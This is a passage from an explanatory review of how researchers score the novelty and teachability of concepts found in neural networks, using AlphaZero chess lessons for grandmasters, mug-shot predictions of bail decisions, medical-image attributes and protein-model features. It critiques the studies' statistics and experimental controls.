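The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. If the teacher gives two moves 80% and 20% and the student gives them 20% and 80%, the divergence is about 0.83, and it falls to zero when the probabilities agree. After 50 passes through the training prototypes, the researchers measure the overlap on the test positions again. The gain is the concept's teachability:

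$$\text{teachability} = \text{overlap after training} - \text{overlap before training}$$

The student never trains on the test positions, so it can't improve by memorising them.

This step removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts, leaving 24 in every 1,000, and the novelty filter then reduced those 24 to about 17. Schut and colleagues attribute the removals in this step to the rule for choosing a student. Most candidates therefore seem to have failed because no suitable checkpoint disagreed with AlphaZero often enough, not because a student tried to learn them and couldn't.

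### Separating the concept from general improvement

A weak player who studies a strong player's moves will probably improve even if the positions have no concept in common. To separate this effect from learning the concept, Schut and colleagues trained some students on random positions from AlphaZero's games and tested every student on both concept positions and random ones.

| Training positions | Test positions | What the result measures |
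|---|---|---|
| Concept prototypes | Concept prototypes | Learning the concept, plus general improvement |
| Concept prototypes | Random positions | Effect of the concept lessons on other positions |
| Random positions | Concept prototypes | Effect of general lessons on the concept |
| Random positions | Random positions | General improvement |

Students taught with prototypes improved much more on the concept than students taught with random positions. Surprisingly, they also improved more on random positions, even though the other students had trained on that kind of position.

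The choice of student may explain this. Each student disagreed with AlphaZero on more than 80% of the concept's test positions, so nearly every prototype corrected a mistake. Random positions would include many that the student already played well and could learn little from. A fairer control would use random positions on which the student also agreed with AlphaZero less than 20% of the time.

Combining the four results also gives an estimate of how much of the gain is specific to the concept. Suppose prototypes raise agreement by 30 percentage points on the concept and 15 on random positions, while random lessons raise it by 8 and 5. Prototypes then beat random lessons by 22 points on the concept and 10 on random positions. Better general teaching doesn't explain the 12-point difference.

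Schut and colleagues also report that AlphaZero would have needed between 10,000 and 250,000 iterations of self-play to reach the same level on the concept. This shows that prototypes are an efficient way to teach a concept, but part of the advantage comes from having a teacher at all, because the student copies finished answers while AlphaZero had to discover them as it learned everything else about chess.

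The score also measures the student's agreement with AlphaZero, not its playing strength. If AlphaZero has a harmless habit, such as preferring one of two equally good winning plans, a student can learn the habit and score well without playing better. Leaving out near-equal lines, as Schut and colleagues do, reduces this risk. A direct check would compare the student's rating in games played before and after the lessons.

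### What the ignorant student adds to novelty

The teachability filter includes a kind of novelty test, because the student's overlap must be below 0.2. The reference set is what one earlier version of AlphaZero could do, and a concept passes only if that version rarely found the moves.

How much this implies about people depends on the student's checkpoint. The published training curves use a student from 16,000 iterations into training, which might lack concepts that any club player knows. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* describes a period of rapid learning in which many human concepts become predictable from the network's activations, and a student saved before that period ends could lack some of them. If a student from late in training lacked the new concept, that would be better evidence that people lack it too.

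Low agreement doesn't prove that the student lacks the concept either. A student may represent a concept but give more weight to another one. For example, it may notice a chance to gain space but prefer to win a pawn. Training could then change its priorities without adding a concept.

The published rejection rate covers only concepts that some student had lacked. Scoring every candidate on both measures would show how many concepts that failed the teachability filter would have passed the novelty filter, and whether the two filters select different concepts or largely the same ones.

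### The grandmaster study

The four grandmasters were all current or former world champions in some form of the game. According to the Lichess blog post *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, they were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Three were rated between 2700 and 2800, and one between 2600 and 2700.

The study had three phases:

1. Each player tried to find the best move in four puzzles for each of three or four concepts.
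2. The player saw the same puzzles again, this time with the continuations AlphaZero had calculated.
3. The player tried to solve new puzzles for the same concepts.

The researchers divided each concept's puzzles at random between the first and last phases. They never told the players which concept a puzzle illustrated, and asked them to write down their reasoning. They counted an answer as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move.

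Schut reports that each player saw 36 or 48 puzzles. These totals count the puzzles of the first phase twice, because they returned in the second, so nobody saw more than 32 different positions. The journal article gives the number that each player solved:

| Grandmaster | Before teaching | After teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
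| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

The thesis gives the fourth player's final score as 44% (7 of 16), which seems to count a missing puzzle as a failure.

All four players improved, but together they gave only 11 more correct answers. If the puzzles were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the improvement would run from about 4 to 40 percentage points. The first player accounts for five of the 11. The other three together went from 13 of 40 to 19 of 39, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Leaving out the player who improved most is a harsh test, but it shows how much the result depends on one person.

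Results for individual concepts are even weaker. Each of the 13 concepts was taught to only one player, who solved at most four puzzles beforehand and four afterward. Scores rose for eight concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two.

Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, and call it statistically significant. That standard error is too small to fit their other figures. The most even set of gains that matches those figures is two puzzles for five concepts, one for three, none for three, and a loss of one for two, which gives a standard error of 0.32. The average gain is therefore at most about 2.7 standard errors above zero, rather than the seven implied by the reported standard error. That would still be significant at the usual 5% level, but if the real gains were more uneven, the average might not be.

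Schut and colleagues describe the study as preliminary and as a proof of concept. According to the thesis, the players saw only about 10% of the concepts found, and statistical conclusions would need a larger study.

### A provoked weakness and a queen sacrifice

The player who studied one of the concepts solved none of its four puzzles in the first phase and two of the four in the last. Schut and colleagues describe this concept roughly as improving one's own pieces and restricting the opponent's, while using tactical threats against weaknesses. They warn that this description may not capture all of it.

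In one puzzle from the first phase, White has to choose a ninth move. The grandmaster moves a bishop to e3, a natural way to develop the piece. AlphaZero first moves the bishop to g5, which provokes Black into attacking it by moving a pawn from h7 to h6, and then retreats the bishop to e3. Each side has used one extra move, and the only difference is that Black's pawn is on h6 instead of h7.

The difference becomes decisive in one continuation. Black castles, and White exchanges knights on d4 and captures a pawn there with the queen. Black moves a knight to g4, which uncovers an attack on the queen. White ignores the attack and takes the knight, Black takes the queen with a bishop, and White takes the bishop. By the usual count, White has given up a queen, worth 9 points, for a pawn plus a knight and a bishop, worth 6 together.

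With the pawn on h6, Black's king is vulnerable and White has the better position. If the pawn were still on h7, the same queen sacrifice would lose. Queen sacrifices normally bring an immediate gain, such as checkmate, but here White keeps developing pieces.

Schut accepts that provoking a pawn weakness with a bishop is an old idea, but suggests that this slow queen sacrifice may be new. However, the sacrifice appears in a side variation. In the main continuation AlphaZero calculated for the puzzle, White keeps the queen and gets a slight advantage. The grandmaster doesn't mention the sacrifice in the published comment either. The grandmaster calls the bishop move "clever" for familiar reasons that are enough to justify it, since a pawn on h6 makes one of Black's plans less effective and gives White's pawns something to attack.

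In a second puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero prepares to push a pawn to b4 even though this would remove some of the cover for White's king on b1. The player called this plan "not natural". Comments on other puzzles included "something new" and "very nice idea which is hard to spot". These comments suggest that the plans surprised strong players, but a plan can surprise them by combining familiar ideas in an unusual position.

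The two puzzles the player solved after the teaching look quite different. In one, White moves a bishop to push a black rook into passive defence before starting play on the other side of the board. In the other, Black moves a bishop to discourage a pawn advance. Neither solution involves a provoked pawn weakness or a queen sacrifice, so anything the player learned that applied to all these positions must have been more general than either. Schut and colleagues concede that what the examples have in common may not be immediately clear.

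Two correct answers out of four are also weak evidence. Before the teaching, the players solved a quarter of such puzzles on average, and someone with that success rate would get at least two of four right about 26% of the time.

### Other explanations for the improvement

The grandmaster study lacked a control that the student networks had. No group of players studied random positions from AlphaZero's games, and nobody took a test on a concept they hadn't been taught. The players may therefore have learned only how AlphaZero tends to play. After seeing a dozen solutions, a strong player could notice that the answer is often a quiet move and rarely the obvious capture, which would help with almost any concept.

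The journal article discusses a version of this problem, namely that the first puzzles may have primed players to look for complex and counterintuitive moves. It argues that players at this level routinely look for such moves, so priming should affect them less than it would weaker players. Schut's thesis goes further and acknowledges the missing baseline, but argues that the players already work extensively with chess engines, and that learning to look for the patterns an engine would consider would be valuable in itself.

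The first reply is partly convincing, but the players initially agreed with AlphaZero on only a quarter of the puzzles, so they had a lot of room to adapt to its style. The second reply is a good defence of the training as chess coaching, but it doesn't help show that the players learned particular concepts or that the vectors represent anything a person could learn.

The study could have included a control without recruiting more grandmasters. Each player could have taken the first and last tests on six concepts but studied solutions for only three, chosen at random. If scores rose equally for all six, the lessons would have had a general effect. This design would have added 24 puzzles per player, a considerable number given that the researchers limited the puzzles to avoid overburdening the players.

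Counting only AlphaZero's move as correct creates a different problem, because a position may have two moves of nearly equal value, and a player who chose the one AlphaZero didn't would fail the puzzle. The players may also have learned more than their scores show. In the last phase, they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments but then chose another. Schut suggests that they had learned the concept but trusted strategies they knew better.

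A more informative score would measure how much worse the player's move is than the best one. If AlphaZero's move gave White an expected score of 0.60 points and the player's gave 0.59, the player would lose 0.01 points instead of all credit for the puzzle. An independent chess engine should evaluate the moves, so that players don't get credit merely for matching AlphaZero's choices.

The puzzles also varied in difficulty. Random allocation keeps the last phase from being systematically easier, but with four puzzles before the teaching and four after, one player could easily get an easier set after it. If two players had studied each concept and taken the two sets in opposite orders, these differences would have largely cancelled out. Schut and colleagues gave each player different concepts because they wanted to cover as many as possible and couldn't tell in advance which ones people would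 be able to learn.

Lichess makes a different criticism, based on the bishop puzzle. It argues that people often know a concept and notice it in a position but reject the move because they miss something later in the variation. Choosing between ideas may also be harder than finding them. The grandmaster may have considered provoking the pawn but failed to see that White could safely lose the queen four moves later. The wrong answer would then be due to weaker calculation than AlphaZero's rather than a missing concept.

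The players' comments support this explanation, since they sometimes named the right move and rejected it. It explains their improvement less well, because a few puzzles are unlikely to make a world champion better at calculating. But the lessons could have taught the players which lines were worth calculating. Researchers could test this by giving players the critical variations for several candidate moves, without saying which move AlphaZero prefers. If the players then chose correctly before any teaching, they already had the concept.

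### How usefulness and novelty come apart

A familiar concept can have a high teachability score. If a student network from very early in training often leaves its pieces undefended, examples of AlphaZero protecting its pieces would probably improve its moves a great deal, but every club player already knows the idea. The bishop move to g5 is a more advanced case. Provoking a pawn weakness is an established technique, but a grandmaster missed the move and could benefit from studying it to learn when to apply the technique.

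An unfamiliar concept can also be of little use to people. AlphaZero's training doesn't reward quick wins, so it sometimes chooses a slow plan in a position that a grandmaster would simplify and win sooner. The slow plan may follow a pattern that never appears in human games, but it mainly gives a person with limited time and energy more chances to make a mistake.

Drawn positions provide another example. AlphaZero evaluates its moves against the opponent's best replies, while a human player may choose a slightly worse move that is harder to answer. Schut and colleagues include a drawn position in which a grandmaster considered AlphaZero's move the wrong practical choice. A concept behind that move could have a high novelty score, and a student network could learn to imitate it, even if it didn't help anyone win more games against people.

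A concept may also be new and useful to a network but too difficult for people to use. One concept in the study involved playing for space while behind in material. Before being taught the concept, the player found AlphaZero's move in one of the puzzles for it. After the teaching, the player rejected the right move in another because Black had a reply that seemed to keep the extra material. AlphaZero had calculated that the reply would leave Black's rook badly placed. Schut suggests that the concept may be inherently difficult or need more examples. If using it depends on calculating further than people can, more examples won't be enough, and success in teaching it to a network will overstate how useful it is to a grandmaster.

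## Mug shots and medical images: testing concepts against what people already know

Chess game records are an imperfect reference set for judging whether a concept is new, because they show what players did rather than what they knew. Researchers who study courtrooms and hospitals have tried to measure people's knowledge more directly. They compare a network's findings with factors identified in earlier research, guesses by people who are paid for being right, and experts' answers to questions. An American study of mug shots made all three comparisons.

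### Predicting a judge's decision from a face

In the United States, a judge decides within a day or two of an arrest whether the defendant will await trial in jail or at home. By law, the decision should depend on the risk that the defendant will flee or be arrested again. In *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024) studied these decisions in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, where judges jailed about 23% of defendants. They trained a neural network on 22,696 cases to predict the judge's decision from the mug shot alone, and tested it on 9,604 others. They set aside another 19,009 cases until a journal had accepted the paper, then got similar results on those.

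The network predicts whether a judge will jail a defendant, not how the defendant will behave, and it is not very accurate. Given a random pair of defendants, one jailed and one released, it assigns the higher risk of jail to the jailed one 62.5% of the time. Adding the charge, criminal record, age and gender raises this to 78%. Guessing would give 50%, so the face alone provides 12.5 of the 28 points above chance, or about 45%. By another common measure of accuracy, its share is 27%.

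Even so, the face matters a great deal. The jailing rate was 20.4 percentage points higher for the quarter of defendants with the highest predicted risk than for the quarter with the lowest. It differed by only 4.8 points between people arrested for violent and nonviolent crimes.

### How participants found "well-groomed" and "heavy-faced"

Two real faces differ in so many ways that comparing them reveals little about what the network uses. Ludwig and Mullainathan therefore generated pairs of similar faces that differed in predicted risk. They trained a generator to turn a list of numbers $z$ into a realistic mug shot $G(z)$, with similar lists producing similar faces. From a random starting face, they repeatedly changed the list in the direction that raises the predicted risk $m$ fastest. In its simplest form, each step is

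$$z \leftarrow z + \eta\, \nabla_z\, m(G(z))$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Steps in the opposite direction lower the risk. Changing the pixels directly would soon produce something that did not look like a face, but changing $z$ keeps the result realistic. In one published pair, the predicted risk is 13% for one face and 41% for the other.

The first test of the procedure used age, a concept people already understand. Participants picked the older face in 97.8% of pairs, and 81.5% of their descriptions mentioned age or hair colour. The procedure can therefore communicate at least one familiar concept.

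In the jailing experiment, 54 participants each saw 50 pairs and guessed which defendant the judge would detain. They got feedback after each guess and money for correct ones. At first they did little better than chance, but after 30 pairs their accuracy reached 67%. Other participants, who had the same kind of practice with real mug shots, averaged only 51.4%.

The participants then described the differences in their own words, and three research assistants who did not know the findings sorted the descriptions into categories. Nearly 40% of participants had noticed how well-groomed the person was. Ludwig and Mullainathan left the interpretation to outsiders because researchers might read their own ideas into the faces.

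Participants could agree on a name and still be wrong about what the network uses. Another 343 people therefore rated the real mug shots for grooming on a nine-point scale. An increase of one standard deviation in grooming went with a predicted risk 1.7 points lower, so the description did match something in the network's predictions. (Naming tests for image concepts often stop at agreement.)

To find a second feature, the researchers trained a new network on jailed and released defendants matched for grooming and skin tone, so that neither could help it predict the decision. They generated new pairs and showed them to 52 people. About 22% of the comments described a wider, rounder or puffier face, which the researchers call "heavy-faced". Heavy-faced defendants, like well-groomed ones, are more likely to be released.

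Both features are familiar concepts, but their connection with jailing may be a discovery. Ludwig and Mullainathan acknowledge that their procedure cannot produce a concept people do not yet understand, because participants have to name it.

### Turning unexplained variance into a novelty score

The study's first test of novelty asks how much of the network's prediction known factors can explain. The usual measure is $R^2$, the share of the variation in a quantity that a regression reproduces:

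$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (m_i - \hat m_i)^2}{\sum_i (m_i - \bar m)^2}$$

Here $m_i$ is the network's predicted risk for defendant $i$, $\hat m_i$ is the regression's estimate of it, and $\bar m$ is the average. Suppose a network predicts the following risks for four defendants:

| Defendant | Predicted risk | Estimate from gender | Estimate from gender and grooming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, well-groomed | 19 | 20 | 16 |
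| Woman, unkempt | 21 | 20 | 24 |
| Man, well-groomed | 23 | 30 | 26 |
| Man, unkempt | 37 | 30 | 34 |

The average risk is 25, and the squared distances from it add up to 36 + 16 + 4 + 144 = 200. If gender is the only known factor, the best estimates are the averages for women and men. Their squared errors are 1 + 1 + 49 + 49 = 100, so gender explains half of the variation. The other half is a novelty score for the network's predictions as a whole:

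$$\text{novelty} = 1 - R^2(\text{known})$$

Adding grooming reduces the squared errors to 9 + 9 + 9 + 9 = 36, which raises $R^2$ from 0.50 to 0.82. The increase is a novelty score for grooming alone:

$$\text{novelty}(f) = R^2(\text{known} + f) - R^2(\text{known})$$

Grooming scores 0.32, and no named concept yet accounts for the remaining 0.18. If both men were unkempt and both women well-groomed, grooming would score zero, because gender would already provide the same information.

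### What the known factors leave unexplained

The regressions add variables in the order below. Each figure is the share of the variation in the network's predictions that the variables up to and including that row explain, adjusted for the number of variables.

| Variables added | Share explained |
|---|---|
| Gender | 19.5% |
| Age and race | 19.9% |
| Skin tone | 20.4% |
| Attractiveness, competence, dominance and trustworthiness | 22.0% |
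| People's guesses about the judge's decision | 22.3% |
| Well-groomed | 23.6% |
| Heavy-faced | 27.3% |

The four traits come from psychological research on how people react to faces. To make the guesses, participants looked at pairs of real mug shots matched for gender, race and age, and earned money for correct answers. Ludwig and Mullainathan included the guesses because no list of known factors can be complete, and a guess may reflect anything people notice, even if they cannot say what it is.

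Together, the known factors leave 77.7% of the variation unexplained. The two named features account for only 5 percentage points of this, or about 6% of the unexplained variation, which makes their novelty score 0.05. Well-groomed contributes 1.3 points and heavy-faced 3.7, although the split would change somewhat if heavy-faced were added first.

Dell and Rambachan (2026), in *Discovery and Hypothesis Generation with Unstructured Data*, describe about 78% of the predictive signal as unexplained by known facial features. This overstates the unexplained signal, because the network's predictions also vary for reasons unrelated to judges. Ludwig and Mullainathan warn that some of the unexplained variation may be prediction error, and they run a second set of regressions on the judges' actual decisions.

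Those decisions are hard to predict, so all the figures are small. The network's prediction explains 3.31% of the variation, demographics and psychological traits explain 1.62%, and all of them together explain 3.70%. The network therefore adds 2.08 percentage points beyond the known factors, or 63% of what it explains alone. This share is a better estimate of how much of the network's useful signal is new relative to those factors.

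In this test, the evidence for a new connection is stronger for heavy-facedness than for grooming. Without other variables, one more point on the grooming scale is associated with a detention rate 2.0 percentage points lower. Once the regression includes the known factors and heavy-facedness, the difference shrinks to 1.0 point and is no longer significant at the 5% level. Much of the connection between grooming and real decisions therefore overlaps with known factors. For heavy-facedness, the difference falls only from 2.3 points to 2.2.

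All of these scores also depend on how well the researchers measured the known factors. Controlling for a noisy rating of trustworthiness removes only part of trustworthiness, and the rest counts as new. The guesses are probably the weakest control, since individual guesses were right only 51.4% of the time. Averaging many people's guesses about each photograph would better measure what people can see.

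### What lawyers knew about judges

People who answer online surveys may know little about courts, so Ludwig and Mullainathan also questioned 15 staff members of a public defender's office and a legal aid society. They first asked an open question about how judges decide whom to detain. The staff mentioned criminal records and judges' failure to understand the law or appreciate the social circumstances behind a record. Nobody mentioned any aspect of the defendant's appearance other than race.

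The practitioners then looked at pairs of real mug shots and made 360 forecasts. Afterwards, they said which features of a defendant's appearance they thought mattered. A few mentioned something like grooming and one something like a heavy face, but they mentioned other features much more often.

Their forecasts explained 1.65% of the variation in judges' decisions in this sample, about as much as the network's 1.66%. Together, the two explained 3.38%, slightly more than the sum. The combined figure should have been lower if the practitioners had been responding to the same features as the network, so Ludwig and Mullainathan conclude that the two relied on largely unrelated information.

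With only 360 observations, the true figure for the practitioners could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1% to 6%, so the study could easily have missed a substantial overlap with the network. It also did not question the judges, who may know that an unkempt defendant makes a bad impression on them.

### StylEx: expert panels for medical images

Neural networks can sometimes detect things in medical images that doctors cannot. Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023), in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, developed a way to show doctors what such a network responds to. Like the mug-shot procedure, their method produces altered images, but it changes one visual attribute at a time, and a panel of experts interprets the results.

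The method requires an accurate classifier, because a poor one may not have learned anything worth explaining. Lang and colleagues then train an image generator called StylEx on the same images. StylEx learns to reproduce each image while preserving the classifier's response to it, so the generator's internal settings should include the details that affect the classifier.

To find those details, the researchers raise and lower each setting in turn and measure how much the classifier's output changes. They keep the settings that most often change the output by more than 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, and discard any that push it in opposite directions on different images. The panel sees several example images with each attribute increased and decreased.

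Lang and colleagues applied this to eight tasks:

- **Photographs of the outside of the eye:** cataracts, high blood sugar and low haemoglobin (the protein that carries oxygen in the blood).
- **Photographs of the back of the eye:** high blood pressure, smoking and self-reported sex.
- **Chest X-rays:** abnormality, and race or ethnicity.

The panel included machine-learning engineers, social scientists and a clinical specialist for each type of image. An ophthalmologist examined the eye photographs, and a radiologist examined the X-rays. The clinicians suggested what each attribute showed, and the whole panel discussed why it might help the classifier.

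Some of the attributes, such as types of cataract and an enlarged heart, were already well known, so they serve as a check on the method, as age did in the mug-shot study. Others probably reflected who the patients were or how the images were taken. Eye make-up lowered the predicted haemoglobin level, presumably because women are more likely both to wear it and to have low haemoglobin. Underexposed X-rays made the classifier more likely to predict an abnormality.

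The panel also found attributes that seemed medically plausible but did not appear in the literature, including differences at the back of the eye between people who reported being male and those who reported being female. Doctors can learn a patient's sex without an eye photograph, so these differences have little direct use, but they might lead to a discovery about the eye.

The judgement that an attribute was unknown rests on a literature search in English and the opinions of very few clinicians. Discussing an attribute to reach a consensus can correct one person's mistake, but researchers need independent verdicts to measure agreement. A better test would have several ophthalmologists classify each attribute as known, artefact or possibly new before discussing it.

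### A tumour pattern that pathologists found at the same time

The colon cancer case does include agreement figures, and it also shows that a claim of novelty can quickly become complicated. In *Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning*, Wulczyn, Steiner and colleagues (2021) trained a system on microscope slides from 3,652 patients to predict who would die of the disease. The system's first stage, trained on slides where people had marked the tumour, finds the tumour on each slide. The second stage predicts survival from those regions, and it learned from the patients' outcomes without anyone specifying which tumour features were important. The researchers tested the system on two further groups of 1,239 and 738 patients.

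They then ran regressions like those in the mug-shot study. Known clinical factors, such as age, the grade of the tumour and how far it had spread, explained only 18% of the variation in the system's risk scores.

To find out what else mattered, Wulczyn and colleagues cut the slides into small patches and sorted them into 200 clusters by visual similarity. The amount of each cluster on a patient's slides explained 73% of the variation in one test group and 80% in the other. Adding the clinical factors can hardly lower these figures, so the clusters must explain at least 55 percentage points of the variation that those factors don't in the first group, and 62 in the second.

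Much of this may still be familiar to pathologists, because the clinical factors only summarise what they see. Tumour budding, for example, is a known warning sign that Wulczyn and colleagues mentioned but did not include among the clinical factors. Three pathologists described the ten clusters that best explained the scores, mostly in ordinary terms such as "low-grade tumor". One of the ten consisted of out-of-focus regions. It significantly predicted the scores in the first test group but not the second, as one might expect of an artefact.

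The cluster most strongly linked to high risk, which Wulczyn and colleagues called the tumour-adipose feature, showed small groups of abnormal tumour cells next to fat. This feature alone predicted survival almost as well as the full system. Its area under the curve, the measure on which the mug-shot network scored 0.625, was 0.661 and 0.682 in the two test groups, compared with 0.698 and 0.686 for the full system.

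The clusters came from a separate network trained to judge image similarity, not from the survival system's own activations. The feature is therefore a visible pattern that is associated with high scores, and the system may not represent it in that form.

People could learn to recognise the feature. The material included 50 practice patches and 200 test patches, half of which showed it. Annotators identified it with 87.0% to 95.5% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%, and the concordance between pathologists was 93.5%. These results show that people can apply the concept consistently, but not whether it was new to them.

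In the same year, other pathologists reported a similar pattern, which they had found without a network and called SARIFA. *The SARIFA biomarker in the context of basic research of lipid-driven cancers* defines it in colorectal cancer as at least five tumour cells in direct contact with fat cells, with no connective tissue or inflammation between them. These pathologists describe the two features as "very similar but not identical".

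*Converging deep learning and human-observed tumor-adipocyte interaction as a biomarker* reports that they later examined 175 of the network's patches to see whether the patterns matched. A meta-analysis, *Direct tumour–adipocyte contact / Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Area (TAC/SARIFA)*, describes the overlap as substantial and links tumour–fat contact to worse outcomes, although all the studies it includes looked back at existing cases.

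The independent discovery makes it more likely that the pattern is real and not a quirk of one network or one hospital's slides, but it also weakens the claim to novelty. The tumour-adipose feature may have been new relative to the clinical factors and the published literature, but some pathologists were able to see it for themselves. Whether a panel judged the feature to be new could have depended on whether it included those pathologists.

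### Making expert judgement more reliable

Experts who see a finding before they judge its novelty are prone to hindsight bias, the tendency to regard something as predictable once one knows it. An ophthalmologist who sees a vessel grow wider as the predicted blood pressure rises can quickly think of a reason and may conclude that everyone already knew about the link. Ludwig and Mullainathan partly avoided this by asking their open question before showing any photographs, whereas the StylEx panel saw each attribute first.

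Researchers can collect predictions before revealing what the network uses. They could give experts a list of ten features, one real and nine invented, and ask which one the network uses. A second group could learn the answer first and then say whether they would have chosen it. If 20% of the first group chose the real feature but 70% of the second group claimed they would have, the 50-point gap would measure hindsight bias. The experts should also predict the direction of the effect. Someone may expect a heavy face to matter but think it makes jail more likely, so the opposite finding would still be new to them.

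A small panel cannot establish that a fact is unknown. When none of 15 practitioners mentions grooming, the true share who would mention it could still be as high as 18%, at the 95% confidence limit. Lowering that limit below 5% would require 59 practitioners, none of whom mentioned it. Both figures assume a random sample, and colleagues from two offices may share the same blind spots. Publishing the candidate features and inviting anyone to show that they are already known would reach specialists whom a panel misses, such as the pathologists who described SARIFA.

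Experts also know things they don't report. A lawyer might tell clients to shave before a hearing but not mention grooming when asked how judges decide. Forecasts are therefore more informative than answers to open questions. In the practitioner sample, adding the forecasts to the regression reduced the estimated effect of grooming by about a fifth and of heavy-facedness by 8%. These estimates are too imprecise to rely on, but they suggest the practitioners may have responded to grooming more than they said.

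A more direct test would show experts the generated pairs without feedback. The online participants were close to chance on their first pairs, which is good evidence that they did not already have the knowledge, even tacitly. Experts who immediately chose correctly would already have the knowledge, even if they could not explain their choice.

Finally, a feature can stand in for a cause that nobody measured, as eye make-up probably does for sex. Experts can suggest such causes, but their opinion is not enough to rule them out. A tumour can only touch fat if it has grown far enough to reach it, so the feature Wulczyn and colleagues found might repeat what doctors already record about depth. To check, they tested the survival system on tumours in a single depth category, and it did about as well as before. But they tested the whole system rather than the feature alone, and tumours within a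 category can still differ in depth.

Ludwig and Mullainathan considered drug problems, mental illness and poverty as hidden causes. Both features still predicted detention after they controlled for these. But they measured mental illness and poverty by asking people to judge them from the mug shots, so this check would have missed a problem that does not show in a face.

They also considered whether judges might be using the face as a sign of real risk. For that to explain the judges' behaviour, the link between the network's prediction and later arrests would have to be almost twice as strong as they found. But the arrest data cover only defendants whom judges released, and police may react to faces too.

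An experiment can rule out many hidden causes at once. Ludwig and Mullainathan generated faces that varied in grooming or heaviness, paired them with randomly chosen charges and criminal records, and asked online participants whom they would jail. Participants were more likely to jail people who looked less well-groomed or less heavy-faced. Because the pairing was random, the face could not have been a clue to the record. The participants were not judges, however, and Ludwig and Mullainathan conclude that only a field experiment in real hearings could settle whether these features affect judges' decisions.

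## Proteins, animals and held-out classes: scoring concepts against lists of known ones

Scientific collections often come with known concepts already labelled. For example, biologists have labelled the sites on proteins where other molecules bind, and the heads and fins in photographs of fish. A program can compare every feature of a sparse autoencoder with every label, so it can score the novelty of thousands of concepts with little compute. But a feature can lack a match for several reasons unrelated to novelty.

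### The best match between a feature and a label

Suppose a feature is active on 10 photographs, and 8 of them show a fin. The whole collection contains 16 photographs of fins. The feature's precision for "fin" is the share of its active photographs that have the label, 8/10 = 0.8. Its recall is the share of the labelled photographs on which it is active, 8/16 = 0.5. The F1 score combines the two:

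$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2 \times 0.8 \times 0.5}{0.8 + 0.5} \approx 0.62$$

F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. A feature that is active on every photograph has perfect recall for fins, but its precision is poor unless nearly all the photographs show fins.

The researcher calculates F1 for every label $c$ in the list $L$ and keeps the highest value. The novelty score of a feature $f$ is then

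$$\text{novelty}(f) = 1 - \max_{c \in L} F_1(f, c)$$

If no other label fits better than "fin", this feature scores 0.38. A simpler version sets a cut-off, such as an F1 of 0.5, and treats every feature whose best match scores below it as a candidate.

AlphaZero's novelty score compares directions in a layer, whereas this one compares the examples on which a concept occurs. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that two vectors for "ceiling" can point in very different directions, which is a problem for a score that compares directions. With this score, both vectors would match the label "ceiling" as long as both responded to ceilings.

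### Protein features and database labels

A protein is a chain of amino acids, and a protein language model learns to predict hidden amino acids from the rest of the chain. In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on the six layers of a small protein language model, ESM-2. Each layer has 320 neurons, and each autoencoder has 10,240 features. The reference set was 433 concepts from Swiss-Prot, a database of reviewed protein records. Some apply to a single amino acid, and others to a domain, a section of a protein that can be hundreds of amino acids long.

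Recall calculated per amino acid can be low even when a feature detects every instance of a domain. One feature was active at two particular positions in the domains of all 45 tyrosine recombinases in the test set and nowhere else, so its precision was perfect. But it was inactive on the rest of each domain, so its recall was only 0.011 and its F1 about 0.02. Simon and Zou therefore calculated precision per amino acid and recall per domain, counting a domain as found if the feature was active anywhere in it. This raised the feature's recall and F1 to 1.

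This choice lowers the novelty score from 0.98 to zero. The lower score is more sensible because tyrosine recombinases are a known concept. But the feature marks two positions while the label covers the whole domain, so the feature may represent something more specific than the label despite the perfect match. In a group of features for kinases, another family of proteins, three features peaked at different places in and around the same binding site, a detail that researchers would miss if they discarded matched features.

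For each feature and concept, Simon and Zou used 25,000 proteins to choose the best of five activation thresholds. They counted a match only if F1 exceeded 0.5 on those proteins and again on another 25,000. With 433 labels and five thresholds to choose from, some features would otherwise match a label by luck.

The best layer had 2,548 matches between features and concepts. Across the layers, the features matched up to 143 of the 433 concepts, while individual neurons produced at most 46 matches per layer and covered 15 concepts. Yet fewer than 20% of the features matched a Swiss-Prot concept, which leaves roughly 8,000 unmatched features in a layer. (The number of matches equals a quarter of the number of features in a layer, but the method counts pairs, so a feature that matches two concepts may count twice.) About 290 of the known concepts had no matching feature.

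### What the unmatched features respond to

Simon and Zou gave a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, example proteins for each of 1,200 features, along with the proteins' database records and the strength of the feature's response. The model wrote a description of each feature, then used it to predict the feature's strongest response in other proteins. The median correlation between predicted and actual responses was 0.72. The accuracy of a description hardly depended on how well the feature matched a Swiss-Prot concept. Many unmatched features can therefore probably be described in existing terms, and Simon and Zou did not conclude that they had found thousands of new biological concepts.

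One example is a feature for the hexapeptide beta helix, a structural pattern that biologists know by name but that has no label in Swiss-Prot, so the feature is new only relative to that list.

The descriptions may be less exact than the correlation suggests. They were used to predict only a feature's strongest response anywhere in a protein, so a description that named the right family of enzymes could do well without identifying which part of the enzyme mattered. Simon and Zou also left out features that responded strongly to too few proteins, which may have excluded some of the rarest concepts.

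Some mismatches were errors in the database. One feature responds to a single amino acid in the Nudix box, a short pattern that binds metal ions in a family of enzymes. All but one of the proteins that activated it strongly had the Nudix label in Swiss-Prot. In the remaining protein, the surrounding region looked very similar to the labelled ones, and a second database, InterPro, lists a Nudix motif somewhere in the protein, so the Swiss-Prot label was apparently missing. Simon and Zou found a similar missing label for the peptidase S1 domain.

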